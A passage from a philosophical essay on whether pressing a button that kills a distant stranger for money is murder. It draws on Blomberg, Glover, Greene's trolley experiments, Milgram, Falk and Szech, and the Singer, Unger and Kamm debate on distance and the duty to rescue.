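| Norma's estimate of the chance that the button kills | Expected deaths if a million people press | Reward for each expected death |
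|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $5 million |
| One in a million | 1 | $50 billion |

At a 50% chance of death, pressing the button is three times as dangerous as loading one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder, holding the gun to someone's head and pulling the trigger. Norma is not practically certain that anyone will die, so she does not kill knowingly. But if the stranger dies, a jury could easily find that she showed extreme indifference to human life and convict her of murder.

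If the chance of death is 1%, she will probably kill nobody, but taking that chance to get spending money still looks reckless. We don't call surgeons reckless for performing operations with a similar risk, but their patients have agreed to it and hope to benefit, while the stranger has not agreed and gets nothing. If the stranger died, it is less clear whether a jury would call the death murder or manslaughter.

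An eighty-mile drive on American roads has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, and people drive that far to have lunch with a friend. If Norma honestly thinks the risk from pressing the button is that small, and she gets the cash whether or not anyone dies, it is hard to call her reckless. But she has little basis for thinking the risk is that small. People do not usually hand over $50,000 for nothing, so the offer is some evidence that Mr. Steward means what he says.

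In Matheson's story the cash is not in front of Norma when she decides, and this makes her position worse. Her main doubt is whether the whole offer is genuine. If it is a practical joke, nobody will die, but nobody will pay her either, so her only financial reason to press is the possibility that doing so will kill somebody. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the offer is genuine. The expected harm falls to a hundredth of a death, but her expected gain also falls, to $500. At one in a million, she would be pressing for an expected five cents. However small the chance, her expected gain is still $50,000 per expected death.

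Norma does not keep her beliefs this consistent. She treats the offer as genuine when she thinks about Europe and as a hoax when she thinks about the victim. Her theory about a research project would reconcile the two, since psychologists might conceivably pay her without killing anyone. But she has no evidence for it, and she insists on it most firmly just before she presses.

A woman who is sure the box is a toy and presses the button out of curiosity deserves much less blame. She is like someone who pulls the trigger of a gun she believes is unloaded. We may think she should have been more careful, but she has not traded anyone's life for anything.

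Doubt is no help at all to a presser who needs the stranger to die. A sniper who fires from so far away that he has only a 1% chance of hitting his target still kills on purpose if he hits it. The same is true of a presser whose offerer pays on proof of death, however little faith she has in the machine. (If the button is not connected to anything, there is no killing, and the most that anyone could charge her with is an attempt.)

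### The man who brought the box

Norma might also say that Mr. Steward is the real murderer, because he brought the box, set the terms and sent the box back after Arthur threw him out.

In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that a person in Steward's position can be fully to blame for what somebody else freely does. In his example, which uses characters from the television series *The Wire*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and kills Mouzone. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success, and claims that Stringer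 is equally blameworthy for the killing in both cases.

Whether Stringer shoots or talks to Omar, he directly controls only his decision and the movements of his body. After that, a bird could fly into the path of the bullet, or Omar could change his mind. We still hold Stringer responsible for the death when he shoots, because he intended it, foresaw it, and brought it about in roughly the way he expected. All of this is equally true when he talks to Omar, so Blomberg sees no reason to blame him less for that killing.

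If Mr. Steward wants Norma to press the button, and chose her because he thinks she will, he is fully blameworthy for her pressing it, on Blomberg's view. He may also have wronged Norma by tempting her to commit murder, just as Blomberg suggests Stringer may have wronged Omar by corrupting him.

But Blomberg says that Stringer is fully, not solely, blameworthy. By "fully" he means that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar can be fully blameworthy too, because blame is not a fixed amount that the two of them have to divide. Mr. Steward's blame therefore does not reduce Norma's.

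Many philosophers and lawyers disagree with Blomberg about Stringer. Under the "autonomy doctrine" of English and American criminal lawyers, a second person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between the first person's act and the outcome. Blomberg thinks Stringer would therefore escape legal liability. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that Stringer could be responsible for Mouzone's death, but not for Omar's act of killing him. H. D. Lewis was especially certain that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another person's conduct.

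Some of Blomberg's opponents go further and deny that one person can cause another's free act. He replies that ordinary conversation would then be hard to understand, since we ask people for directions and they freely give them because we asked. He also imagines that Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and that Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if Omar does nothing, Stringer has still caused the death. These are good replies to the claim about causation, but they will not persuade someone like Lewis, who seems to have thought that we are never to blame for how our decisions turn out. Blomberg simply assumes that we sometimes are. But anyone who rejects that assumption must also reject it when the killer uses a gun, and so has no reason to think Stringer better for using Omar than for using a gun.

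If Blomberg's opponents are right, Norma's own choice is the free act that breaks the connection between Mr. Steward and the death, so she alone answers for the killing. The autonomy doctrine would not necessarily clear Mr. Steward, though, because criminal law has separate rules for people who solicit or encourage a crime.

One detail in Matheson's story gives Norma a better argument. Mr. Steward says the bell "is connected to our office". The button is apparently a kind of doorbell, so somebody there presumably hears it and arranges a death. In that case Norma is in Stringer's position, and someone else does the killing.

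Stringer only told Omar the truth, however, while Norma knows that the bell means "go ahead". Blomberg discusses a closer example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Don switches on a light, knowing that this will signal his accomplices to do something dreadful. Mele thinks that Don is responsible for giving the signal "in a first-class way", although all he directly does is move his hand. Unlike Don, Norma may not want the people at the office to succeed. Blomberg's argument is mainly about people who intend what the other person does. He says that people who recklessly bring about someone else's wrongdoing are to blame for it, but not fully. If Norma is certain what the office will do, she is worse than reckless, and there seems to be little moral difference between ringing the bell and telephoning a hired killer.

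In the film, the death at the end happens because Arthur decides to shoot his wife. The autonomy doctrine would be a poor defence for the couple who pressed, because Arthur faces a terrible threat to his son and is hardly free to choose. They could more plausibly say that they never imagined anything so cruel. Blomberg would give this some weight, since he thinks a person is not to blame for the brutality of a killing if she had no reason to expect it. But Matheson's Mr. Steward guarantees only that Norma will not know the victim and will not have to watch. Unlike Chateaubriand and Landau, he never says the death will be painless, and Norma does not ask.

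The people who press the button in the film could not plead entrapment under American law on the ground that they were being tested. That defence is for people whom the police have induced to commit a crime, and Steward is not a policeman. The Model Penal Code also withholds it from people who have injured a third party.

### Somebody else would press it

In the television version, Norma has one more excuse. Mr. Steward is going to offer the box to other people, and one of them will eventually press the button, so she may as well have the money.

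In the episode, it is a mistake to excuse Norma by saying that someone else would have pressed the button instead. Mr. Steward moves on to the next person after she presses, and presumably he would have moved on if she had refused. The next person gets the same offer either way, so Norma's press adds a death. The excuse would work only if Mr. Steward wanted exactly one death and kept making the offer until someone pressed.

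Suppose that he will go next door at ten o'clock if Norma refuses, that her neighbour is certain to press, and that the same stranger will die. Her refusal would give the stranger an extra hour of life and her neighbour $50,000. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a similar case in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (cited here from the 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). A scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but takes a job in it because another scientist would do so if he refused. Glover observes that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer too. Few of us take the argument seriously in those cases, but he thinks it is very hard to answer if we judge acts only by the difference they make.

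A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this achieves little, for a reason he takes from David Lyons. We have to describe the act fully before we imagine everyone doing it, and the full description includes the fact that someone else would have done it anyway. If everybody pressed in cases where the next person was certain to press and kill the same stranger, almost nothing would change. We can get a different answer by leaving the next person out of the description, but that ignores a fact about the consequences.

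Glover puts more hope in side effects. If the scientist refuses the job, he might find more useful research to do, and his refusal might make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes it, he may come to despise himself, or the dishonesty it requires may spread to the rest of his life. Some of this applies to Norma, who would have to lie to Arthur about where the money came from. But she presses in secret, so refusing would not influence any colleagues, and it would not free her to do anything else. Glover admits that one can always construct a case in which the side effects favour the wrongdoer, such as a scientist with no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work. The button case could easily be adapted in the same way.

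Appealing to side effects, such as strain on the killer's marriage, also seems to miss the main objection to killing a stranger for $50,000.

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay on British arms sales, argues that almost every torturer or member of a death camp's staff in a repressive regime could have said that somebody else would have done the job, but what they did was still impermissible. Some of them may deserve sympathy because they faced punishment or death if they refused. That reduces their blame but does not make their actions right.

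This is convincing as a counterexample, though a consequentialist could reply that one more torturer made no difference either. The essay still needs an explanation, and Foot's account of negative duties supplies one. Norma and her neighbour each owe it to the stranger not to kill him, and the neighbour's readiness to break that duty does not release Norma from hers. If it did, the neighbour could be released in turn by someone else's readiness to kill, and fewer people would be to blame for the stranger's death as more became willing to kill him.

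A related excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts. Each lunch consists of a hundred beans, and they realize that nobody would notice losing one. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave with all the food, each satisfied that he has harmed nobody. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count a small contribution as a fraction of the total. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) point out that the total is easy to state here, since every villager has lost all hundred beans.

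Suppose the offerer gives buttons to a hundred people, and each press makes the stranger's pain worse by an amount too small for him to feel. Under Glover's principle, each presser is responsible for a hundredth of his agony. The principle works less well if the buttons kill him, because death is not a matter of degree. If fifty presses are enough and the other ninety-nine people will all press, the last presser adds nothing. Glover accepts the same about an extra vote for a candidate who has already won, so his principle gives him no objection to the last press. But the last presser is like a member of a firing squad who knows that the prisoner is innocent and that the others will hit him. Most of us would blame that shooter, even though the prisoner would have died without his bullet.

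## Switches, pushes and remote machines: experiments on harm at a distance

Almost everybody agrees that Norma should not have pressed the button, and they would say the same if she had used a pistol or a knife. Asking people about her would therefore teach psychologists very little about which features of a killing affect our judgement. Instead, they have mostly used cases in which one death saves several lives, because people disagree about those. They change one detail and see whether approval rises or falls.

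Other researchers give people a switch, or an offer of money, and watch what they do to a victim who is real or seems to be. Evidence about what people do is best kept separate from evidence about what they judge to be wrong, since someone might judge two killings equally wrong and still find one much easier to carry out. Landau's show of hands falls between the two, because it asked people what they would do.

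### Four ways off a footbridge

In Thomson's switch case, a bystander can save five people by using a switch to turn a trolley. In the footbridge case, he can save them only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of using the switch and object to the push. But unlike using the switch, pushing the man requires the bystander to stand next to him, touch him and use his own strength.

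Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, wrote four versions of the footbridge case to find out which of these differences matters. In every version, Joe can save five workmen by dropping a sixth, who is wearing a heavy backpack, onto the track. The trolley will kill him and stop. The 468 participants, recruited in public places in New York and Boston, each read one version and rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

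| What Joe does | Is he beside the man? | Does he touch him? | Do his muscles move him? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to the man | Yes | No | No | 5.14 |
| Opens the trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 5.02 |

Each row differs from the next in only one respect. Moving Joe away from the man made no difference that the researchers could detect. The average even fell slightly, whereas anyone who thinks that distance makes a killing look better would expect it to rise. Using a pole instead of bare hands made no clear difference either. The one gap that chance does not easily explain is the full point between the pole and the nearby switch. (The paper gives averages, not the percentage who approved, but the yes-or-no answers led to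 the same main results wherever the researchers collected them.)

Greene and colleagues call the factor behind that gap personal force. An agent uses it when his muscles produce the force that strikes the victim, whether through his hands or through a rigid object. Stabbing someone involves personal force because the arm drives the blade, but shooting someone does not, because an explosion drives the bullet. By this test, killing someone by pressing a button doesn't involve personal force, and neither does shooting someone from a yard away.

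The researchers also worried that readers might not believe the story, since few people expect a man with a backpack to stop a trolley. They asked people what would probably happen if Joe tried it, and adjusted the ratings for the answers. Readers who expected a worse outcome than the one described gave lower ratings, so what looks like a moral objection can be doubt about the facts.

A second group, made up of 91 volunteers recruited online, read about a speedboat that must lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers in time. The passenger cannot swim. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "permissible", pushing him out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.3. People disapproved less when the killing involved no personal force, but their average rating was still on the forbidden side of the scale.

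The result about distance is less certain than the result about force. Only 82 people read the remote version, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Operating a remote switch at a railway is also very different from making a wish in Paris that kills a man in China. Nagel and Waldmann found in *On having very long arms* that people think they have a stronger duty to help when their means of helping are close to the victims, but the presser's duty is to refrain from killing.

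### Force and intention

In all four footbridge versions, Joe needs the man's body to stop the trolley, so he harms the man as a means. Greene and colleagues ran another experiment, with 366 readers, to test whether personal force still matters when the death is a side effect.

In two of the new stories, the man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that will turn the trolley. In one, Joe runs for the switch and cannot help knocking the man off. In the other, he deliberately pushes the man out of the way to reach it. In the remaining two stories, Joe works a switch from a distance and sends the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five. A man on the loop dies in both, but in one his body stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy weight behind him does.

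The deliberate push averaged 4.98, while the other three stories averaged between 5.8 and 6.3. Readers objected most when Joe harmed the man both intentionally and by hand. They did not much mind him using physical force if the collision was a side effect of the route he took, or using the man on the loop if he did it with a switch.

If that is right, most people would hardly care whether Norma aims at the stranger's death, because she uses no personal force either way. But the researchers' own reanalysis of nineteen older dilemmas makes this less certain. Where there was no personal force, people still rated killing as a means worse than killing as a side effect, at 3.58 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale. With personal force the gap was wider, at 2.92 against 4.53. So people would probably judge someone who pressed the button because they needed the stranger dead somewhat more harshly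 than Norma, but the difference would be smaller than if both had used their hands.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to killing for money. People might give a push a low rating because they recoil from it, or because the shock makes them think less about the five workmen. Pressing the button saves nobody, so only the first explanation would apply to Norma.

### The same dilemmas in 45 countries

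In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect of personal force using versions of Greene's stories with 27,502 people in 45 countries. In all three groups of countries (Western, Southern and Eastern), people thought it less acceptable to kill with personal force than without it, in both the trolley and the speedboat stories.

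The evidence for a combined effect of force and intention was weaker. The researchers found strong evidence for it in the Western countries, but their main analysis was inconclusive in the other two groups. That analysis left out 81% of the participants, including people who failed attention checks, found the stories confusing or already knew about trolley problems. When the researchers included everyone, they also found strong evidence for the combined effect in the Eastern countries, but only with the trolley story. They suspect that readers outside the West may have struggled with the speedboat story, which was written for Americans.

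In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas and also found that judgements depended on personal force, intention and who benefits from the killing. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same broad pattern in every country, though people's willingness to sacrifice one person for several varied considerably between countries.

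Bago and colleagues did not include Greene's remote trapdoor, so their replication strengthens the finding that personal force matters but not the finding that distance does not. The finding about distance still rests, as it did in 2009, mainly on a comparison of 82 people with 160.

### Milgram's four distances

The most famous experiments on hurting somebody at different distances are Stanley Milgram's, which he ran at Yale in the early 1960s and later described in his book *Obedience to Authority*. Each participant thought he was helping with a study of memory. Whenever another man, the learner, gave a wrong answer, the participant had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner an electric shock. The learner was an actor and felt nothing. The supposed shocks went up in steps of 15 volts to 450 volts, and if the participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue.

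Milgram tested forty men at each of four distances:

- The learner was in another room, and the participant could neither see nor hear him, except when he pounded on the wall at 300 volts. Twenty-six of the forty went all the way to 450 volts.
- The learner was in another room, but his protests came through the wall. Twenty-five went all the way.
- The learner sat in the same room, about eighteen inches away. Sixteen went all the way.
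- The learner got a shock only when his hand was on a metal plate. At 150 volts he refused to put it there, and the experimenter ordered the participant to force it down. Twelve went all the way.

The participants pressed the same switches throughout, so effort does not explain the drop from twenty-five to sixteen. Hearing the learner's protests made almost no difference, but having him in the room made a large one. Forcing his hand onto the plate adds something close to personal force, although the electricity does the harm. The further drop from sixteen to twelve in that condition fits Greene's finding, but with groups of forty it could easily be chance.

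The learner's presence may have mattered because, as Milgram suggested, it is harder to hurt a man who can watch you do it, which would involve shame as well as sympathy. His presence may also have made it harder to doubt that he was in pain. In a later questionnaire, little more than half of Milgram's participants said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Participants who only heard the learner thump on the wall could doubt his pain more easily than those who watched him writhe. If such doubt explains some of the difference, distance affected what the participants believed as well as how they felt. Norma had a similar doubt, telling herself that the button was probably part of some psychological research.

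Milgram's participants had a different motive from that of the woman who presses the button for money. A scientist was ordering them to go on, and they could keep their small payment even if they stopped. The experiments are therefore evidence about how proximity affects obedience, and we have to guess how it would affect a person's willingness to kill for money.

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer put people through Milgram's full procedure. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger used the version in which participants heard the victim through a wall, and stopped everyone after 150 volts. By then 70% were ready to continue, slightly fewer than in Milgram's experiment. This supports Milgram's claim about obedience, but Burger did not vary the distance, and nobody seems to have rerun all four of Milgram's distance conditions with people who believed the shocks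 were real.

### The ladybird machine

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly in an experiment published in 2017. They used ladybirds because people tend to find them lucky or cute and would be somewhat reluctant to kill them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the procedure. A research assistant showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt and demonstrated how it ground up any ladybird that fell in. Each student then received ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules, with instructions to kill at least two, to test the machine properly, and as many of the others as they liked.

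Some of the students sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from a different room while they watched and listened over a video link. Half of this remote group believed the machine was in the same building, and the other half believed it was across the country. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybirds died.

Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those who worked it remotely. Whether the remote students thought the machine was down the corridor or across the continent made no significant difference. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

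This does not quite fit Diderot's theory that we are unfeeling about what we cannot see. The remote students could see and hear the machine, and they still killed more. Perhaps a screen makes the victim seem small, as distance does in his example of the man who looks no larger than a swallow. Or perhaps some students suspected the video was a recording, in which case the experiment has the same difficulty as Milgram's.

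The instructions are a more serious weakness. Everyone had to kill two ladybirds, so the experiment measured how many more they would kill, not whether they would kill any at all. They were offered no reward for killing. Most of us also kill insects without much thought, even if we spare ladybirds. Rutchick and colleagues, who had drones in mind, called their result the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing. Their claim seems to rest on this one experiment, which is weak evidence for predictions about killing people.

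### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to have a real mouse killed. Participants saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing process, and learned that their own mouse was young, healthy and likely to live for about two more years. Then 124 of them chose between letting the mouse live and receiving nothing, or having it killed and receiving ten euros, and 45.9% took the money.

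Falk and Szech's experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to running the button case. Participants could have a mouse killed by choosing an option, someone else carried out the killing, and the money was theirs to spend. Unlike Norma, they had no reason to think it was a hoax, and they had seen what the death would be like. The obvious weakness is that the victim was a mouse. Many people who would never kill a human for money eat meat and put down traps, so we can't infer much about how many would refuse $50,000 to kill a stranger from the half of participants who refused ten euros to kill a mouse. The experiment also cannot show the effect of distance, because Falk and Szech did not vary it.

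Falk and Szech varied whether people decided alone. In one version, a seller who had a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split twenty euros. If they agreed, both got their share and the mouse died. 72.2% of the sellers accepted ten euros or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 75.9%, and the average price of a mouse's life was 5.10 euros. When they gave a separate group of people a list of prices to consider alone, the offer had to reach 47.50 euros before about 72% would let the mouse die.

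Falk and Szech thought that trading weakens moral standards because buyer and seller can share the guilt, each sees other people trading, and haggling distracts them from the mouse. They expected the larger market to weaken standards further, since a seller there can tell himself that somebody else will sell a mouse if he does not. Glover's weapons scientist uses the same excuse. But the difference between the two markets was too small to be statistically significant, so the experiment is little evidence that the excuse made people more willing to kill.

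The conclusion about markets has not held up well. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that Falk and Szech had compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining. Falk and Szech had also used each seller's lowest price over all ten rounds, so a seller who refused in nine rounds and agreed in one counted as willing to kill.

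To separate the effect of the market from that of repetition, Bartling and colleagues had some people decide alone and others bargain, either once or over ten rounds. In place of the mouse, they used a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. Anyone who took money for themselves, up to 20 francs, stopped the donation. The original gap between one decision made alone and ten rounds of trading appeared again, but the extra treatments showed that repetition, not the market, caused it. Their 2023 journal version reaches the same conclusion.

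Keeping money that would have paid for an operation is closer to letting someone suffer than to killing, so their experiment is not an exact replacement for the mouse. But repetition still matters to the button case, because Norma also held out at first. Leaving the box with people for a fortnight might persuade more of them to press the button than raising the reward would.

The mice that participants did not save really died, but all the mice were surplus animals, bred for research that had no use for them, and laboratories normally kill such mice. Falk and Szech bought the ones that participants chose to save and kept them in comfortable conditions. So a participant who turned down the money rescued a mouse, while one who took it let a mouse be killed as already planned, much like someone who accepts money to let a countdown run. But Falk and Szech explained this only afterwards. It is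 fairer to judge the people who took the ten euros by what they believed, which was that a healthy mouse would live if they said no.

### Does the cause of a judgement discredit it?

These experiments give some support to the view that people kill more readily when the victim is in another room, and good support to the view that they object less to a switch than to a push. Neither finding would make the presser less guilty. Greene's readers said how acceptable an act was, so they were judging its wrongness, not how much blame Joe deserved. Milgram and Rutchick counted switches and ladybirds and did not ask for moral judgements. To infer the presser's culpability from their results, we would need a further claim about what people deserve blame for, which those counts cannot establish.

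Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, thinks that experiments can still change our moral views by showing us what our judgements respond to. His argument runs as follows:

1. People judge it worse to kill a man by pushing him than by working a switch, and personal force explains much of the difference.
2. Personal force does not matter morally. If a friend phoned from the tracks to ask whether to sacrifice one man for five, we would not reply that it depends on whether he would have to push.
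3. So when our judgement depends on personal force, it is responding to something that does not matter, and we should trust it less.

Greene argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014) that once we discard such judgements, the ones that remain favour consequentialism. He also distrusts the doctrine of double effect, because the distinction between means and side effects may reflect only the limits of how our minds represent actions.

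But the three steps don't establish which judgement we should change. If there is no moral difference between using the pole and using the trapdoor, we could decide that the pole is not as bad as it seems, or that the trapdoor is worse than it seems. Greene prefers the first answer for the footbridge, since five people will live, but only the second is plausible in the button case. Stabbing a stranger for $50,000 is clearly wrong even if personal force is morally irrelevant, so we should conclude that pressing the button is just as bad, even though it feels milder.

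The psychological theory that Greene favours explains why killing by pressing a button might feel milder. Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have suggested that types of action pick up good or bad feelings from their past results, and that these feelings can persist even when we know those results will not follow. Most of us learned as small children that pushing people can hurt them. This would also explain why people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, although a trigger is a kind of switch and they know that nobody will get hurt. The buttons we press mostly do useful things, such as calling a lift. If the theory is right, we should expect pressing a button to cause little alarm even when it kills someone, and that lack of alarm is no evidence that the act is a lesser wrong.

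Critics of Greene reply that finding the cause of a judgement does not discredit it, since all judgements have causes. A girl may believe that seven and five make twelve only because her teacher made her recite it, but her belief is still true. A cause counts against a judgement only if it would have produced the same judgement whether or not the judgement was right. The language of the question may be a cause of this kind. An overview of trolley research in New Statesman (2025) mentions studies of whether people answer differently in their second language, and Bago and colleagues accepted only native speakers to avoid the problem. If a push seems more acceptable in a foreign language, we can ignore the difference, because nobody thinks that what is right depends on the language of the question.

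To treat personal force in the same way, we have to agree that it is morally irrelevant, and no experiment can show that. Greene's evidence that it is irrelevant is what we would say to a friend on the phone, which is another intuition about a case. If intuitions are suspect because they have psychological causes, this one is too. Greene largely accepts the point about method, saying that he is not deriving an "ought" from science and that science can only reveal conflicts among the moral beliefs we already hold. But then his argument rests mostly on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, which someone could have thought of without doing any experiments.

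Professional philosophers still distinguish the cases, even though they have had more time than most people to think about them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 63% favoured turning the trolley and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured pushing the man off the footbridge and 56% opposed it. These results suggest that Greene's second step alone will not settle what one should do on the footbridge. They do not refute him, because the cases differ in more than personal force and philosophers may have the same reflexes as everybody else.

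The critics might also say that personal force usually accompanies something that does matter. Outside psychology experiments, a man who pushes someone off a bridge nearly always means to harm him, so a feeling that warns us against pushing people will usually be right and is worth keeping. But this does little to show that using the pole is more wrong than using the nearby switch in Greene's comparison. In both cases, Joe stands beside the man and drops him in front of the trolley for the same purpose and without his consent. It is hard to name anything else that could make one act more wrong. Greene seems to be right about this comparison, and his conclusion counts against the person who presses the button.

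Using personal force may still be evidence of a person's character. A man who kills a stranger with a pole for money has to overcome a revulsion that would stop most people, so we may reasonably fear him more than someone who presses a button. The woman who presses the button could argue that she deserves less blame because she felt so little revulsion. This is the best defence of her that the experiments can support, and it has some force for people who act in a moment, as Norma does in the film. But Adam Smith argued that people can know better even when they feel almost nothing, and in Matheson's story Norma has two days to think and her husband tells her that it is murder.

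## The drowning child and the distant famine: whether distance changes a duty

Milgram and Rutchick studied people who harm somebody, but philosophers who argue about distance have mostly written about people who fail to help, such as a man who walks past a drowning child or a woman who throws away a charity's letter. Someone who presses the button might hope to use that debate to argue that if we owe less to strangers who are far away, perhaps killing one of them is a smaller wrong.

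### Singer's pond

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, observed that Britain had given £14.75 million to help them, while its share of the money sunk in Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. He thought that private citizens of rich countries were doing no better, and argued that they were failing in a duty:

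1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. We can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that we would otherwise spend on things like fashionable clothes, which are not of comparable importance.
4. So we ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

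Singer illustrates the duty to prevent bad things with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. To argue for aid to Bengal, Singer needs only a weaker duty, to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Even this duty would change how most well-off people live, since they could nearly always do without another coat to help another refugee.

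Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name he will never know. We may be more likely to help someone near us, but he says this does not show that we ought to help that person first. In his view, anyone who accepts impartiality cannot discriminate against someone merely for being far away. He accepts that we can sometimes judge a neighbour's needs better, which may once have been a good reason to look after one's own town. By 1971, however, relief organisations had observers in Bengal who could direct aid to people there almost as well as a donor could help someone on his own street.

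The appeal to impartiality is not enough to show that distance is irrelevant to duty. A rule that everyone should do more for whoever is near them favours no particular person or nation, since it applies to Bengalis as much as to Londoners. We accept other rules of this kind, such as the rule that parents should feed their own children first. The rule about nearness may be a bad one, but to show that, Singer has to do more than point out that it treats near and far people differently.

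### Unger's sedan and envelope

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, agreed with Singer's conclusion but doubted that general principles would persuade many people. People can always trust their reactions to particular cases instead, which would require them to give much less money. So he set out to show that those reactions are unreliable.

In the Vintage Sedan case, you stop your restored Mercedes for a man who is calling for help. He has badly cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, but his blood would ruin your leather seats. You drive off, and he loses the leg. In the Envelope case, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send it, but you throw the letter away, and they die.

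Most people say that driving off was seriously wrong and that throwing the letter away was not wrong at all. Yet several obvious differences between the cases point the other way:

| | Vintage Sedan | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | Over $5,000 | $100 |
| Number of victims | One | More than thirty |
| What each victim loses | A leg | His or her life |
| Are the victims responsible for their plight? | Largely | No |
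| Did they get into it by doing wrong? | Yes, by trespassing | No |

Unger tests whether distance explains the difference in people's judgments by changing how far away the victims are. In the Bungalow Compound, the letter reaches you on holiday in Haiti, and some of the children you could save are only a few feet from you, but most people still say that you may throw it away. In the CB Radios, the injured man calls you by radio from ten miles away, and most people still say that it is seriously wrong to drive in another direction. Unger also examines other differences, such as whether the victim is a foreigner and whether anyone else could help, and concludes that none of them matters morally, alone or in combination.

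Unger thinks we are really responding to how conspicuous the need is, meaning how strongly it attracts and holds our attention. A need can be in plain view and still be inconspicuous. New Yorkers may have a good view of a shabby man lying in a gloomy street and hardly register that he needs anything. When a need is inconspicuous, he says, we fall into "futility thinking". We dwell on the vast suffering that will remain whatever we do, and overlook the part we could prevent. Seeing a man bleeding in front of us can stop us thinking this way.

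To show that conspicuousness has no moral weight of its own, Unger asks whether we should save ninety-nine strangers whose need is conspicuous or a hundred whose need is just as great but less conspicuous. We should save the hundred. The example is convincing, but it shows only that conspicuousness counts for less than one extra life in a hundred, so it might still break a tie.

Unger's evidence about what most people say is thin. By his own account, he asked students, colleagues and friends, but not systematically. He gave a draft of the book to a research psychologist at his university, who offered the necessary experiments to graduate students as a dissertation project, but none wanted it. Unger also has no measure of conspicuousness, so it is easy to call a need conspicuous whenever people condemn those who ignore it.

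In a review of Unger's *Living High and Letting Die*, Feldman (1998) points out that Unger takes back much of his argument in the last chapter. There Unger holds that to call an act wrong is to say, roughly, that it falls too far short of the standards that apply in the present conversation. Everyday standards are lenient, so someone who says over breakfast that it is all right to throw away UNICEF's letter is telling the truth. Feldman objects that even the stingiest person could agree with this, since he would only have to admit that he does wrong by stricter standards than his own. Even if Unger is right about the word "wrong", his account will not help the presser, because everyday standards are not lenient about killing people for money.

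### Kamm's two ponds

In *Outsiders* (2004), Singer wrote that, as far as he was aware, nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such. Frances Kamm had already disputed it in *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000).

Kamm compares pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In one pair, you are visiting a foreign country. In the first case, you walk past a pond in which many children are drowning, and you alone can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop him out. In the second, the children are drowning in a distant part of the country. You alone know about it, and you can again certainly save one by putting $500 into a machine. The children are foreigners in both cases, and you pay the same amount for the same result. Kamm thinks that you have a stronger duty to pay when the pond is near you.

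She does not conclude that you may let the distant child drown. Both duties could be strong enough to require you to spend $500, and the difference between them might matter only if the price rose to $50,000 or if you had to choose which child to save.

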